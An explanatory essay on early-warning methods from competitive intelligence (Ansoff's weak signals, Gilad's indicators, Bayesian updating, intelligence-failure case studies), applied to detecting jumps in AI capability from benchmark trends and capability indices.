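# Early signal analysis from competitive intelligence, applied to spotting jumps in AI capability

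## What early signal analysis is and how companies do it

Competitive intelligence is the legal gathering and analysis of information about a firm's outside environment to support the firm's decisions. That environment includes competitors, customers, suppliers, new technologies, politics and the economy. Early signal analysis is the part of the field that looks for risks and opportunities before they are obvious. Some practitioners define the whole field by that task.

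Competitive intelligence became a distinct business discipline in the United States during the 1970s and 1980s. Michael Porter's *Competitive Strategy* (1980) supplied much of the analytical framework. In 1988 Ben and Tamar Gilad published a model for running intelligence inside a company, and many American firms adopted it. In 1998 the consulting firm Futures Group reported that 82% of companies with annual revenues above $10 billion had an organised intelligence system.

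People who follow artificial intelligence have a similar problem. A few companies build the most capable AI systems, largely in private, and occasionally one of those systems turns out to be much better than the earlier trend implied, which is called a capability jump. Governments, security teams and rival developers would like to know about a jump before the launch announcement, but most of them have only public evidence. Companies have been trying to get this kind of early warning about their own markets for about fifty years.

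### Market research and espionage

A market research report gives facts about a market, such as its size and its buyers. Company libraries and information departments collect and distribute these reports, along with financial filings and press clippings. An intelligence analyst may use the same sources, but must also judge what is likely to happen and what the firm could do about it. Some people in the field say that information counts as intelligence only if someone can act on it.

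The practice differs from industrial espionage because it is legal. Analysts read annual reports, listen to executives' speeches, walk around trade shows and talk to a rival's customers and suppliers, while spies steal documents, bribe staff or break into computers. Some legitimate methods can come close to espionage. Interviewing a rival's former employee is standard in competitive intelligence, but it stops being legitimate when the interviewer starts pressing for trade secrets.

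### Ansoff's argument

Most work on early signals goes back to H. Igor Ansoff (1918–2002), a Russian-American mathematician and one of the founders of strategic management. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) began by observing that most of the firms caught by the oil crisis of the 1970s had modern forecasting and planning systems. This was puzzling because the strategic surprises that had overtaken large firms since the early 1950s were usually blamed on a lack of such systems.

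Ansoff held that news of threats and opportunities reached managers too late for an effective response, and that the corporate planning cycle was too slow for fast-moving events. He proposed a system for handling issues as they arise instead of waiting for the planning cycle, which he named strategic issue management. Because news arrived late, he also proposed that firms start responding to weak signals, which are early, ambiguous pieces of evidence that a significant change may be coming.

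Early signal analysis is based on the premise that large breaks with the past give some sign beforehand, and that a firm with enough warning can avert the threat or take the opportunity. Arnold (1981), in *Strategische Unternehmensführung und das Konzept der "Schwachen Signale"*, a German critique of a version of the idea that Ansoff published in 1976, describes the habit Ansoff wanted to break. Managers ignore vague information until it becomes specific, and by then they have lost much of the time they had to respond. Conventional planning encourages this because it starts with a decision and then looks for the information that decision requires. Ansoff reversed the order, so that the firm starts with whatever it knows now, however little, and asks which decisions that knowledge already makes feasible.

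To make this workable, he divided knowledge of a threat into five stages. Mankelwicz and Kitahara list them in English in *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*. The stages are easier to follow with an invented example, a Detroit car maker in about 1970 that earns most of its profit from large cars that use a lot of fuel.

1. A sense of threat. The planners suspect that cheap petrol will not last, but cannot say why.
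2. The source of the threat. They trace the worry to America's growing dependence on imported oil, and to the bargaining power of the governments that export it.
3. The concrete impact. They know roughly what will happen, on what scale and when: exporters will cut supply and the price of fuel will shoot up.
4. The available responses. They know what the firm could do, such as selling a foreign partner's small cars or redesigning its own range.
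5. The outcome. They can project profit and market share under each response.

A signal counts as weak while the firm is still at stage one or two. On Mankelwicz and Kitahara's reading, Ansoff's complaint was that managers search too little and too late after noticing such signals, not that they simply overlook them.

A firm can respond at three levels, from weakest to strongest: awareness, flexibility and direct action. Each can be directed outward, at the firm's relations with its environment, or inward, at the firm itself, which makes six strategies. The car maker might use them as follows.

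| | Outside the firm | Inside the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Follow the oil negotiations and the sales of small imported cars | Work out how much of the profit depends on large cars |
| Flexibility | Agree an option to sell a foreign maker's small cars | Equip assembly lines to switch between large and small models |
| Direct action | Launch a small car and change prices and advertising | Retool the engine plants and move engineers to small cars |

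The firm's response grows as it learns more about the threat. At stage one, the planners can justify little beyond awareness, which costs a few salaries. Once they know that the trouble will come from oil exporters, an option on a partner's small car starts to look like cheap insurance, even though nobody knows when the crisis will come. Retooling the engine plants would be ruinous if petrol stayed cheap, so it has to wait until the firm understands the threat and its own alternatives fairly well.

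Early signal analysis lets a company respond sooner. Suppose a new car line takes four years to design and tool up. A firm that waits for the embargo of October 1973 has its small car in the showroom in late 1977. A firm that bought the option at stage two can sell a partner's car within months of the embargo, and it has spent very little if the embargo never comes. *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight* (Ilmola and Kuusi, 2006) describes a related problem from Ansoff's later work. As markets speed up, companies have less time to react, but they need more time as they grow larger and more complicated. They therefore have to start responding earlier and earlier, on increasingly poor evidence.

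Ansoff (1980) later described two versions of strategic issue management, one for strong signals and one for weak ones, and compared both with ordinary periodic planning. He gave criteria for choosing among the three, so he did not expect every firm to use the weak-signal version.

### What makes a signal weak

The "weak" in "weak signal" describes how the evidence looks, not how much the coming event will matter. The word has caused confusion: de Almeida and Lesca (2019) report in *Collective intelligence process to interpret weak signals and early warnings* that executives often tell them they would rather have strong signals. A typical weak signal is an unfamiliar, ambiguous fragment with no evident connection to anything else the firm knows, and it is surrounded by a lot of useless information. Two people in the same company can disagree about whether it is of any interest.

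de Almeida and Lesca also separate prediction from anticipation, and the distinction matters for any field that tracks progress with a graph. Prediction fits a curve to most of the past observations, say 80% of them, and extends the curve forward. The other 20% count as outliers and drop out. Anticipation goes back to those outliers, because a break with the past will probably show up there before it bends the curve. The figures only illustrate the idea, and most outliers are measurement error or luck. Still, an analyst who wants warning of a surprise cannot get it from a method that discards surprising observations at the start.

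Arnold doubted that any of this could work. Ansoff never said how to recognise a weak signal in advance, and he illustrated his scheme with historical cases, where everyone already knows which information mattered. Weak signals may be just the information that people can pick out afterwards, in which case a system built on them would warn too late. Arnold added that a manager needs some prior idea of the event to recognise a vague clue as more than noise. Ansoff also didn't explain how to estimate, at the time, how long the firm has between the signal and the event, although his scheme of graduated response depends on that interval.

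Arnold also objects to Ansoff's advice itself on two grounds. He calls it circular, because when a company's knowledge is vaguest, Ansoff recommends monitoring the environment, which means responding to a weak signal by looking for signals. He also argues that managers who are told to expect a crisis at any moment will get used to the warning and stop paying attention.

The charge of circularity is the easier one to answer, because assigning two people to study oil politics for a year is a real decision with a budget, even if it produces only information. The charge of hindsight is much harder to answer, and it still applies. *Revisiting Ansoff's weak signals*, a systematic literature review, still finds a need for conceptual clarity and a shortage of research on how to analyse signals after they are collected. Ansoff himself conceded that even the best advance efforts do not make a firm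 immune to surprise. *Preparation, Not Prediction* (2026), an account of his legacy, places his emphasis on an organisation's readiness to detect and respond to change, more than on predicting the future. On that reading, his claim is more modest and easier to defend.

### Gilad's early warning system

Ben Gilad, co-author of the 1988 organisational model, turned the idea into a company routine called strategic early warning. Analysts identify the risks that could upset the firm's strategy, monitor indicators for each risk, and prompt management to act when the indicators move.

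An indicator is an observable event, chosen in advance, that would make the change being watched for more likely. The Detroit planners might write down "fuel stops being cheap" as a risk, then list what they would expect to see beforehand: American oil wells running close to full output, exporting governments winning better terms from the oil companies, and buyers gradually switching to small imported cars. Each item has a date and a source, and somebody checks it every month. This partly answers Arnold's objection about hindsight, because the list exists before the event and anyone can compare it with what happened. It also supplies the prior idea that he said a reader of signals must have. However, the system covers only the risks that somebody in the firm thought of.

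Gilad suggests that intelligence staff spend about 20% of their time on early warning. The rest goes to more ordinary work, such as helping the sales force or comparing the firm's costs with a rival's.

The third part, getting managers to act, tends to be where the process stalls. Gilad largely blames blind spots, his term for beliefs that stop senior people from seeing a change. Ansoff gave a similar account, which Ilmola and Kuusi set out as three filters between the environment and a decision. The surveillance filter consists of the methods a firm uses to collect information, and anything those methods miss goes no further. The mentality filter is the set of assumptions managers use to interpret what arrives. The power filter operates when a signal threatens somebody's position and that person neglects or delays it. In Detroit, for example, a report on small cars might have to go through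 the head of the large-car division.

Ilmola and Kuusi studied these filters at a global energy company in April and May 2004, while it was looking for new ways to grow. Staff anonymously submitted observations of recent changes in the business environment. Each participant then rated 40 of these signals, chosen at random, for relevance to the company's future. The researchers expected an open question to bring in a wider variety of signals, and group discussion to produce deeper arguments about a narrower set. They concluded that the stated objective and the scanning method both strongly affect the results. If a company asks its staff only about known competitors, that choice therefore partly determines its forecast.

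### The intelligence cycle

Early warning usually runs inside a wider routine, a cycle of five steps: planning, gathering, analysis, dissemination and feedback.

Planning means meeting with decision makers to find out what they need to know. Practitioners record the answers as key intelligence topics, which analysts use to choose where to look. De Almeida and Lesca warn that working from a list of topics treats the environment as a place where the right answer already exists and only has to be found. This works for a question about a rival's prices, but less well for a change that no one has thought to ask about, and decision makers have usually asked nothing about a subject before a weak signal appears.

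Companies gather information from primary and secondary sources. Primary sources include executives' speeches, annual reports, direct observation and conversations with people who know the rival. Secondary sources are what outsiders have written, such as press articles and analysts' reports. Practitioners generally put their time and money into conversations, partly because everyone can read the internet, so it seldom gives one firm an edge, and partly because it contains a lot of misinformation. De Almeida and Lesca likewise rate personal contacts and direct observation as the richest source of anticipatory information. Software can now search large volumes of news for candidate signals, but de Almeida and Lesca hold that only people can interpret them.

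For the analysis step, they recommend a small working group from different parts of the firm, chosen for their knowledge of the subject. The members compare the fragments and argue about what could connect them until they have one or more plausible accounts of where the market might go. Most companies skip this stage and just look for answers to questions set in advance.

Dissemination means delivering the findings to the decision makers. Managers often ignore written reports or see them as a threat to their own position, which is one reason to include managers in the group discussion. In the last step, feedback, the analysts study how managers responded and adjust the next round of planning.

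MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Vigilant Companies Gain an Edge in Turbulent Times*, based on research into 118 companies, emphasizes the early steps of signal analysis. The most vigilant companies stood out for how systematically they decided where to look and how to explore, not for their tools. They scanned beyond familiar territory, wrote guiding questions to direct scarce attention, ran targeted analyses of the signals they picked up, and tracked the most intriguing ones. It is harder to establish whether this kind of vigilance also improves a company's results.

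### How much a clue is worth

An analyst mainly needs three quantities to judge how far to believe a clue. The base rate is how often the event happens overall, whether or not the clue appears. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the clue appears when the event is coming than when it is not. The false alarm rate is how often the method signals the event in cases where it does not happen.

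Suppose a firm wants to know whether a rival will launch a major product in the next three months, and its clue is a burst of job advertisements for sales staff. The firm has records for 200 comparable quarters. A launch followed in 20 of them, so the base rate is 10%. The burst of advertisements came before 12 of the 20 launches, or 60%. It also appeared in 18 of the 180 quarters without a launch, a false alarm rate of 10%. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 10%, or 6.

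Now the advertisements appear. They have appeared in 30 quarters altogether, and a launch followed in 12 of those, so the chance of a launch is 40%. The same answer comes from a rule that needs no table of past cases:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

The odds before the clue are 20 to 180, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by 6 gives 6 to 9, and 6 out of 15 is 40%.

A good clue has raised the probability fourfold, but a launch is still less likely than not. In this example 18 of the 30 alarms, or 60%, are false. The false alarm rate of 10% is the share of cases without a launch that still set off an alarm, and it is easily misread as the share of alarms that are false. That share grows as the event gets rarer. With a base rate of 2% and the same clue, the odds rise from 1:49 to 6:49, and the chance of a launch is only about 11%.

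A second clue multiplies the odds again. Starting from the 10% base rate, one clue with a likelihood ratio of 6 would raise the chance of a launch to 40%, and a second would raise it to 80%. This holds only if the clues are independent of each other, both when a launch is coming and when it isn't. Two newspaper stories based on the same leak count as one clue. The absence of a clue is also evidence. A launch followed in 8 of the 170 quarters without the advertisements, so their absence lowers the chance from 10% to just under 5%.

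Ansoff's graduated response fits a simple calculation. Ignoring side effects, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the event times the loss it would prevent exceeds its cost. A step that costs $1 million and would prevent a $10 million loss is worth taking at any probability above 10%. One that costs $60 million and would prevent a $100 million loss needs a probability above 60%. At 40%, the firm should take the cheaper step and hold off on the other. A vague signal can therefore be enough to justify some decisions but not others, and if an analyst reports it without a probability, the manager has to guess which decisions it supports.

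In practice nobody has 200 comparable quarters, so analysts estimate the base rate from a handful of cases and the likelihood ratio from judgement. The result is rough, but the exercise is useful because it makes them ask how often the same clue turns up when nothing is about to happen.

### Four terms from AI

An AI model is a program that has learned its abilities from large amounts of data, and a frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models, usually by the share of tasks each model gets right.

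An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numerical values learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can run, test and modify it, whereas outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls. A reasoning model works through a problem in a long series of intermediate steps before answering. These steps take more computation for each question, and they help most in subjects like mathematics and programming.

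## Whether early signal analysis works for companies

There are many case studies of companies that spotted a change early, but very little systematic evidence that looking for early signals makes companies more successful. The benefits may take years to appear, and by then competitors and the wider economy have also affected the results. Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, tried to address this problem by measuring how well firms prepared for the future in 2008 and then checking the same firms' performance in 2015. They studied corporate foresight, which includes early signal analysis but also covers what a firm does with the signals.

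### A seven-year study of European companies

In the autumn of 2008, Rohrbeck and Kum asked 467 European multinationals, each with annual revenue above €100 million, to fill in a questionnaire. Of these, 135 took part, but 52 gave incomplete or inconsistent answers, which left 83. Rohrbeck and Kum found profit figures for 70 of the 83, and only 42 of those were listed on a stock exchange and so had a market value. Aarhus University's own summary of the study (Schrøder, 2018) mentions only the 70.

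Thirty-five of the questions asked about three steps in the firm's foresight practices: perceiving (picking up signals), prospecting (working out what they mean) and probing (trying out responses, for example with a prototype or a new venture). Rohrbeck and Kum graded each step from 1 to 4 and used the lowest grade for the firm as a whole, reasoning that the weakest step limits the others. Ten more questions asked how complex and how volatile the firm's environment was. Rohrbeck and Kum used the higher of these two grades as the firm's need for foresight, since either condition can create that need. They then sorted the firms into four groups by the gap between practice and need.

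| Group in 2008 | Foresight practices | Average profitability, 2015 | Average change in market value, 2008–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | Match the need | 16% | +75% |
| Neurotic | Exceed the need | about 10% | −6% |
| Vulnerable | One level short | about 10% | about +38% |
| In danger | Two or more levels short | about 9% | −1% |

Profitability averaged 12% in the firms' industries and was four percentage points higher among the vigilant firms, hence the headline claim that they were 33% more profitable. Market value grew by 25% across the sample and by 75% among vigilant firms, or "200% higher" growth.

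Rohrbeck and Kum also compared the most and least profitable fifth of firms in each industry. In 2015, vigilant firms made up 63% of the top group and 24% of the bottom group. Between the two dates, 40% of vigilant firms moved up a performance group, compared with 9% of all other firms. Only one vigilant firm moved down.

These differences are large, but they are weak evidence about early warning itself. The study did not record whether the firms issued warnings, how many came true or how many were false alarms. Only 14 of the 35 practice questions concern perceiving, and because a firm's lowest grade determines its score, a firm with excellent scanning and poor follow-through scores badly. At best, the study supports the full set of practices used together.

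The samples are also small. Rohrbeck and Kum counted any difference above 15% as significant, which is a rule of thumb and not a statistical test. If the top and bottom groups each held 14 of the 70 firms, roughly nine firms in one group were vigilant and three in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in twenty. The market-value result is shakier, because it spreads 42 firms over four groups and reports averages, which a few firms can raise sharply. In a group of ten, the average would be 75% if eight firms grew by 25% and two grew by 275%.

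Another possibility is that well-run firms both scan more and earn more, without the scanning causing the earnings. Rohrbeck and Kum checked for this by comparing preparedness with profits in 2008, and found that the top performers were less prepared than the worst ones. They suggest that successful firms see little reason to prepare. This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but capable new managers could still have set up a foresight unit and separately turned the business around over the next seven years. The researchers say that a larger study should control for past performance, research spending and ownership. Some of the upward movement may also have happened anyway, since firms that start near the bottom tend to drift back towards the average, but that drift would not explain why the vigilant firms ended up above average.

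To look for causes, Rohrbeck and Kum examined individual firms. One chemicals supplier got 40% of its revenue from graphite electrodes and failed to anticipate that they would become a commodity. However, the researchers chose these cases because they fitted the predicted pattern, so the cases illustrate the theory without testing it.

The poor results of the "neurotic" firms are weak evidence that a company can do too much scanning, because only about 13 of the 83 firms were in this group. Rohrbeck told Schrøder that companies too focused on the future fail to relate to the present.

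### Why managers dismiss signals

*Compensating for perceptual filters in weak signal assessments* (van Veen, Ortt and Badke-Schaub, 2019) found that the barriers to using outside signals were mostly inside the company. The researchers interviewed 13 top managers of leading Dutch companies, each of whom described a recent case in which outside information had led the company to change direction. The interviews covered 47 signals, most of them from outside the company, and 63 mentions of barriers that stopped the company from using such information. Of those mentions, 37 concerned the organisation, such as groupthink or a failure to share information, 16 concerned the manager's own limitations, and only ten concerned the outside environment.

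The managers compensated for this in two ways. Some deliberately looked for information that did not fit their picture of the market, so they gave odd observations more attention instead of less. They also put off judging a signal until they had discussed it with people from different backgrounds. Van Veen and colleagues had not expected this from Ansoff's account of the filters between a signal and a decision.

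Every manager in the sample ran a successful company, and unsuccessful managers may have the same habits, so it is impossible to say whether the habits contributed to the success. The managers also described signals from memory, after they knew how things had turned out. Seven mentioned important signals they had missed at the time, and the true number is probably higher because people cannot recall signals they never noticed.

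*Building Hyper-Awareness* (Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones, 2023) argues that many companies are now good at detecting signals but dismiss them as anomalies because they have no good way to find out what the signals mean. Kodak, for example, saw the shift to digital photography, and Xerox saw the rise of the graphical interface. Discussion alone often fails to settle what a signal means because participants bring their existing biases to it, so the paper recommends small experiments instead.

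One study covered 139 pilot projects between start-ups and a large German mobility company, and included interviews with 15 executives. In one pilot, a start-up built virtual-reality entertainment for passengers that responded to the vehicle's movement. Test users liked it, but the department involved dropped the idea because it was not a priority. A few months later, top management saw the results and decided to invest. Another pilot, which used machine learning to find defects on production lines, worked well technically, but the company ended it after finding too few places to use the technology. Both pilots gave the company some evidence to use in place of arguments about a vague signal.

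About 15 of the programme's innovations ended up in the company's products, services or processes. Shankar and colleagues had no comparison company, and one of the researchers worked at the firm, so the study is better as a description of the method than as proof that it works. The method also relies on experiments, such as inviting a start-up to build a prototype, and a company cannot run a pilot with a rival's secret product.

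### Signals need a hypothesis

A more basic objection, which Arnold also raised, is that a signal means nothing until someone has a hypothesis that makes it relevant. Silberzahn, in *Why you should not rely on weak signals to predict the future*, gives the example of an FBI agent in Arizona. Two months before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the agent reported that several men from the Middle East were training at a flight school, and recommended a national investigation. The agent's supervisor judged drug trafficking, bank robberies and violent crime more urgent. Silberzahn argues that the FBI would have listened, rather than treating the report as one strange thing among many, if it had already suspected an attack on airliners.

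Silberzahn's second example comes from Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence who studied why the Japanese attack on the American fleet in December 1941 came as a surprise. Her book *Pearl Harbor* (1962) showed that the warning signs were scattered across several government agencies. Some were lost among the many other signals that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy slowed others, and secrecy rules kept some from people who could have used them. The book's foreword attributes the surprise to "a poverty of expectations", a preoccupation with a few familiar dangers.

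Silberzahn overstates the case, because better information would have helped the US Navy as well as better assumptions. He says that the Navy had broken the Japanese navy's codes, had every signal it needed, and was surprised only because its assumptions were wrong. According to a history from the Naval History and Heritage Command, the messages that the Americans could read did not disclose the Japanese fleet's movements, which appeared only in naval messages they had not yet read. The head of the US Navy repeatedly warned his Pacific commanders in late November that Japan was about to attack, and most of the evidence pointed to the Philippines.

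The general objection still holds after this correction, because nobody can estimate a clue's likelihood ratio without first specifying the event. Flight lessons might be strong evidence of a hijacking plot but no evidence of a bank robbery.

Silberzahn adds that an opponent can exploit anyone who reacts to every signal. He writes that Bin Laden spread rumours of attacks to exhaust Western security services. Terrorists who learn that the police monitor fertiliser purchases can also switch to another weapon, and the lack of suspicious purchases then gives the police false reassurance.

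### Cevolini's paradox and hindsight bias

Cevolini (2016), in *The strongness of weak signals*, takes Arnold's objection about hindsight further and argues that the concept of a weak signal contradicts itself. People care about weak signals because they point to big changes, but only someone who already knows the outcome can know that a particular signal did so. Cevolini concludes that every signal about society's future is weak, which makes the distinction between weak and strong signals of little use.

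The paradox is less of a problem for an analyst who works with probabilities, who only needs to know that a clue makes a major change somewhat more likely. But it seriously weakens stories like Kodak's as evidence for the method, because people who collect such stories start from a known disaster and work back to its signals, so they miss the similar signals that came to nothing.

Psychologists have measured a related problem called hindsight bias, in which people who know how an event turned out overestimate how well anyone could have foreseen it. *Hindsight bias* (Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage, 2003) explains one way it can arise, using the example of two colleagues who bet on the American presidential election of 2000. Peter picked Al Gore. After George W. Bush won, Peter forgot about the bet and, when reminded, recalled having picked Bush. On this account, he could not retrieve his original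 choice, so he reconstructed it from what he knew about the candidates. The result had changed that knowledge without his noticing, because he now assumed that Bush was charismatic, though he had not known before the election whether he was.

An earlier review of 128 studies, which Hertwig and colleagues discuss, found that the bias is smaller among people who know the task well. Experienced managers may therefore describe the signals they saw more reliably than most, but experience does not remove the bias. A written forecast is a better safeguard, because Peter could have checked it.

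### Choosing indicators in advance

Defenders of early warning agree that signals need a hypothesis, but reply that analysts can write the hypotheses down first, as they do in Gilad's system. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes how American intelligence agencies developed this approach after Pearl Harbor, mainly for use against the Soviet Union. Analysts think through how a surprise attack might happen, identify indicators of the most dangerous possibilities, collect intelligence on those indicators where they can, and prepare defences or at least an earlier warning.

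The commission found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not done this for aircraft used as weapons. It believed such an analysis would soon have shown that the attackers' main difficulty was finding someone willing to die and able to fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been an obvious thing to watch, and the Arizona report might have reached somebody looking for it.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) turned the approach into a mathematical model. The analyst starts with a list of the situations that could be developing and assigns a probability to each. After each new signal, the analyst updates the probabilities and decides whether to issue a warning or wait for more information, weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of warning too late for anyone to respond.

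Blum and Paté-Cornell tried the model on Pearl Harbor and concluded that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misinterpreted. Analysts who only collect messages can easily overlook silence. To use it as evidence, they have to compare how likely it would be if the fleet were in home waters with how likely it would be if the fleet were sailing to attack. The probability of any particular attack stayed fairly low, but the possible losses were so large that a warning could still have been worthwhile. However, Blum and Paté-Cornell built their example more than 70 years later, when they already knew to include Hawaii among the possible targets.

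Even when the right hypothesis is on the list, analysts may dismiss it. In August 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration considered a suicide hijacking by Bin Laden's organisation, but judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to negotiate the release of prisoners. Military planners thought of an exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped it as too unrealistic. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of threats. Somebody has to decide which hypotheses deserve indicators and regular attention, and that choice can be wrong.

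### What other fields can borrow

The case for naming an event and its indicators in advance rests mainly on logic. Doing so takes little effort and lets the analyst interpret clues, and a dated record protects against hindsight bias. The Dutch managers' habits and the German company's pilot projects are also sensible, but there is little evidence that they improve decisions.

None of these studies counted how many warnings came true, how many were false alarms, or how much time the correct ones gave anyone to respond, so there is no success rate for other fields to use. People who use the method to watch for jumps in AI capability will have to keep that record themselves, after first deciding what counts as a jump.

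## Deciding what counts as a capability jump

The key intelligence topics that guide a company's analysts originated with Jan Herring, a former CIA officer who set up Motorola's intelligence unit in the 1980s. Herring sorted what senior managers wanted to know into three groups: decisions they would soon face, surprises they wanted to hear about early, and rivals or other players they needed to understand. KMWorld's *Corporate Espionage or Intrapreneurship* describes the topics as the priorities by which the field has traditionally judged all its work.

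"Warn us about a jump in AI" is too vague to be a topic until the analyst finds out what the manager would do with the warning and how long that would take. Advice in SecurityWeek for corporate security teams starts with the assets the business has to protect, because those determine which attackers and threats matter. Applied to AI warnings, the same approach leads to quite different questions for four typical users.

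| Who is asking | What they need to know | What they could do | Rough lead time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software security team | Will attackers soon have a model that can break into our systems? | Install fixes faster, take old systems offline | Weeks to months |
| Government | Could a model help someone attack a power grid or build a weapon, and who will have it? | Test models, prepare emergency services, pass a law | Months for tests, a year or more for a law |
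| Investor | Will the new model change which companies make money? | Buy or sell shares | Days, if other investors don't know yet |
| Safety researcher | Is AI speeding up the development of AI? | Build new tests and safeguards | Several months |

A warning two weeks before a launch gives the investor plenty of time and lets the security team make its most urgent repairs, but it comes too late to help a legislature. The users also differ in how many false alarms they can tolerate. A security team can act on fairly weak evidence, because installing fixes early is worthwhile even if no dangerous model appears.

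The same figures can count as a jump for one user and not for another. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company grows any faster than before. This faster total growth matters to an investor in the whole industry, but a safety researcher can learn very little from it.

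A list of topics also has a drawback, because some topic always ends up at the bottom. Reviews of intelligence failures, including the British inquiry into the Falklands, have repeatedly found that the subject analysts missed had been a low priority. Someone who watches only for programming and hacking ability could similarly miss a jump in biology.

### Four events that people call a jump

People use "capability jump" for at least four events: one model scoring well above the trend, a lasting change in the trend, a first success at a task that matters, and a new developer reaching the frontier. Any of these can happen without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

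To show that one model is well above trend, an analyst needs to fit a line to the scores of earlier frontier models and check that the new score is above the usual scatter around it. The research group Epoch AI publishes such a line for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. On 9 June 2026 the line stood at 162, with a 90% prediction interval, the range in which nine out of ten new frontier models should land, of 159 to 167. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that day, scored 162.5. That was the highest score on the index, but it was within the interval and so not a jump. Epoch's line includes Fable 5 itself. Leaving the new model out would be a stricter test, since a very high score pulls the line towards it. About one frontier model in twenty should land above the interval even if the trend hasn't changed, so an analyst who checks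 every release will get an occasional false alarm.

A lasting trend break takes longer to establish, because later models have to stay on the steeper path. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the company's own trend line. Nine days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only 1.0 point above that line, within its normal error, according to a company statement quoted in a reader's response to *Over eight months of progress in two*. The reader concluded that Mythos had probably not sped up the company's research much. That was a reasonable first guess, but Opus 4.7 was a weaker model than Mythos, so its score could not show whether Anthropic's best models had left the old path. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* applies a more demanding test by comparing how well straight and bending trend lines predict scores left out of the fit. Three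 of its four measures showed an acceleration, apparently driven by reasoning models.

To identify a first success, the analyst names the task in advance and waits for a verified completion under controlled conditions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes such an event as a minimum threshold for hacking ability. The task is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and a model crosses the threshold when it first completes every step. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six out of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two.

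This kind of jump can result from steady progress. If a model gets each of 32 independent steps right 90% of the time, it completes the chain in about 3% of attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds in about 52%. An average over many benchmarks could rise smoothly while the attack goes from rarely working to working about half the time. A run of failures is also weaker evidence of inability than it seems, because a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time.

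A new developer reaches the frontier when outside testers find its best model level with the leading one, within the margin of error. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It scored 157.3 on Epoch's index, about five points below Claude Fable 5, so by this standard Moonshot had not reached the frontier. If it had, the best score could have stayed the same, and a safety researcher who tracks only that score would have seen no change. The event would still have mattered to a government that wants to know who will have a dangerous capability.

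### Months ahead of trend

Few people know what seven points on an index mean, so analysts often convert the distance into time:

months ahead of trend = (model's score − trend line on the release date) ÷ points the line rises per year × 12

Epoch's line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year. A model seven points above it is six months ahead. In June 2026 the upper edge of the prediction interval was about five points above the line, so a model had to be a little over four months ahead to score above the interval.

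How many months ahead a score puts a model depends heavily on the trend line used. Epoch's line for non-reasoning models rises only about 6 points a year, so a model seven points above it is 14 months ahead. When OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, in September 2024, it scored four points above that line, or about eight months ahead, but was still inside the prediction interval. The full o1 model followed in December and was well outside the interval, at more than eight points above the line and about 16 months ahead. An analyst who raised the alarm in September would have been right, but on evidence that could have been chance. Waiting for a score outside the interval would have taken another three months. Epoch drew this line afterwards, using models up to February 2025, so an analyst at the time would have had a slightly different one.

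### The objection that the scale is not even

The formula assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay supported by the research organisation Forethought, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature on a cold day as on a hot one. But on a ten-question maths test, nobody can say whether going from four correct answers to six is as large an improvement as going from six to eight.

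Epoch's index has the same problem in a less obvious form. Its statistical model assumes that a benchmark score rises along an S-shaped curve as an AI model's capability overtakes the benchmark's difficulty. On a standard version of that curve, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. The curve is a convention, and other shapes that fit the data about as well would space the models differently, although according to the essay this affects only the fine detail.

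The choice of tests could be a more serious problem. From 2024 on, researchers produced many new benchmarks in maths, programming and multi-step reasoning, just as companies began to release models that were especially good at these tasks. By the essay's calculation, the newer benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Some of the acceleration in 2024 may therefore come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. The time horizon, the testing organisation METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete half the time, may have the same kind of flaw. METR combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the trend steepens at about the point where the two sets meet. If both measures share this distortion, their agreement is weak confirmation. The essay calls the evidence of distortion far from conclusive, since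 newer benchmarks could separate models more sharply without distorting anything.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows how much the choice of scale can affect the apparent size of a jump. Its time horizon was 719 minutes, compared with 293 for Opus 4.5. In minutes, that increase is larger than all previous progress in AI combined, which is hard to believe, but it is only about 1.3 doublings. On Epoch's index, Opus 4.6 scored five points higher than its predecessor and was still two points below the trend line for frontier models.

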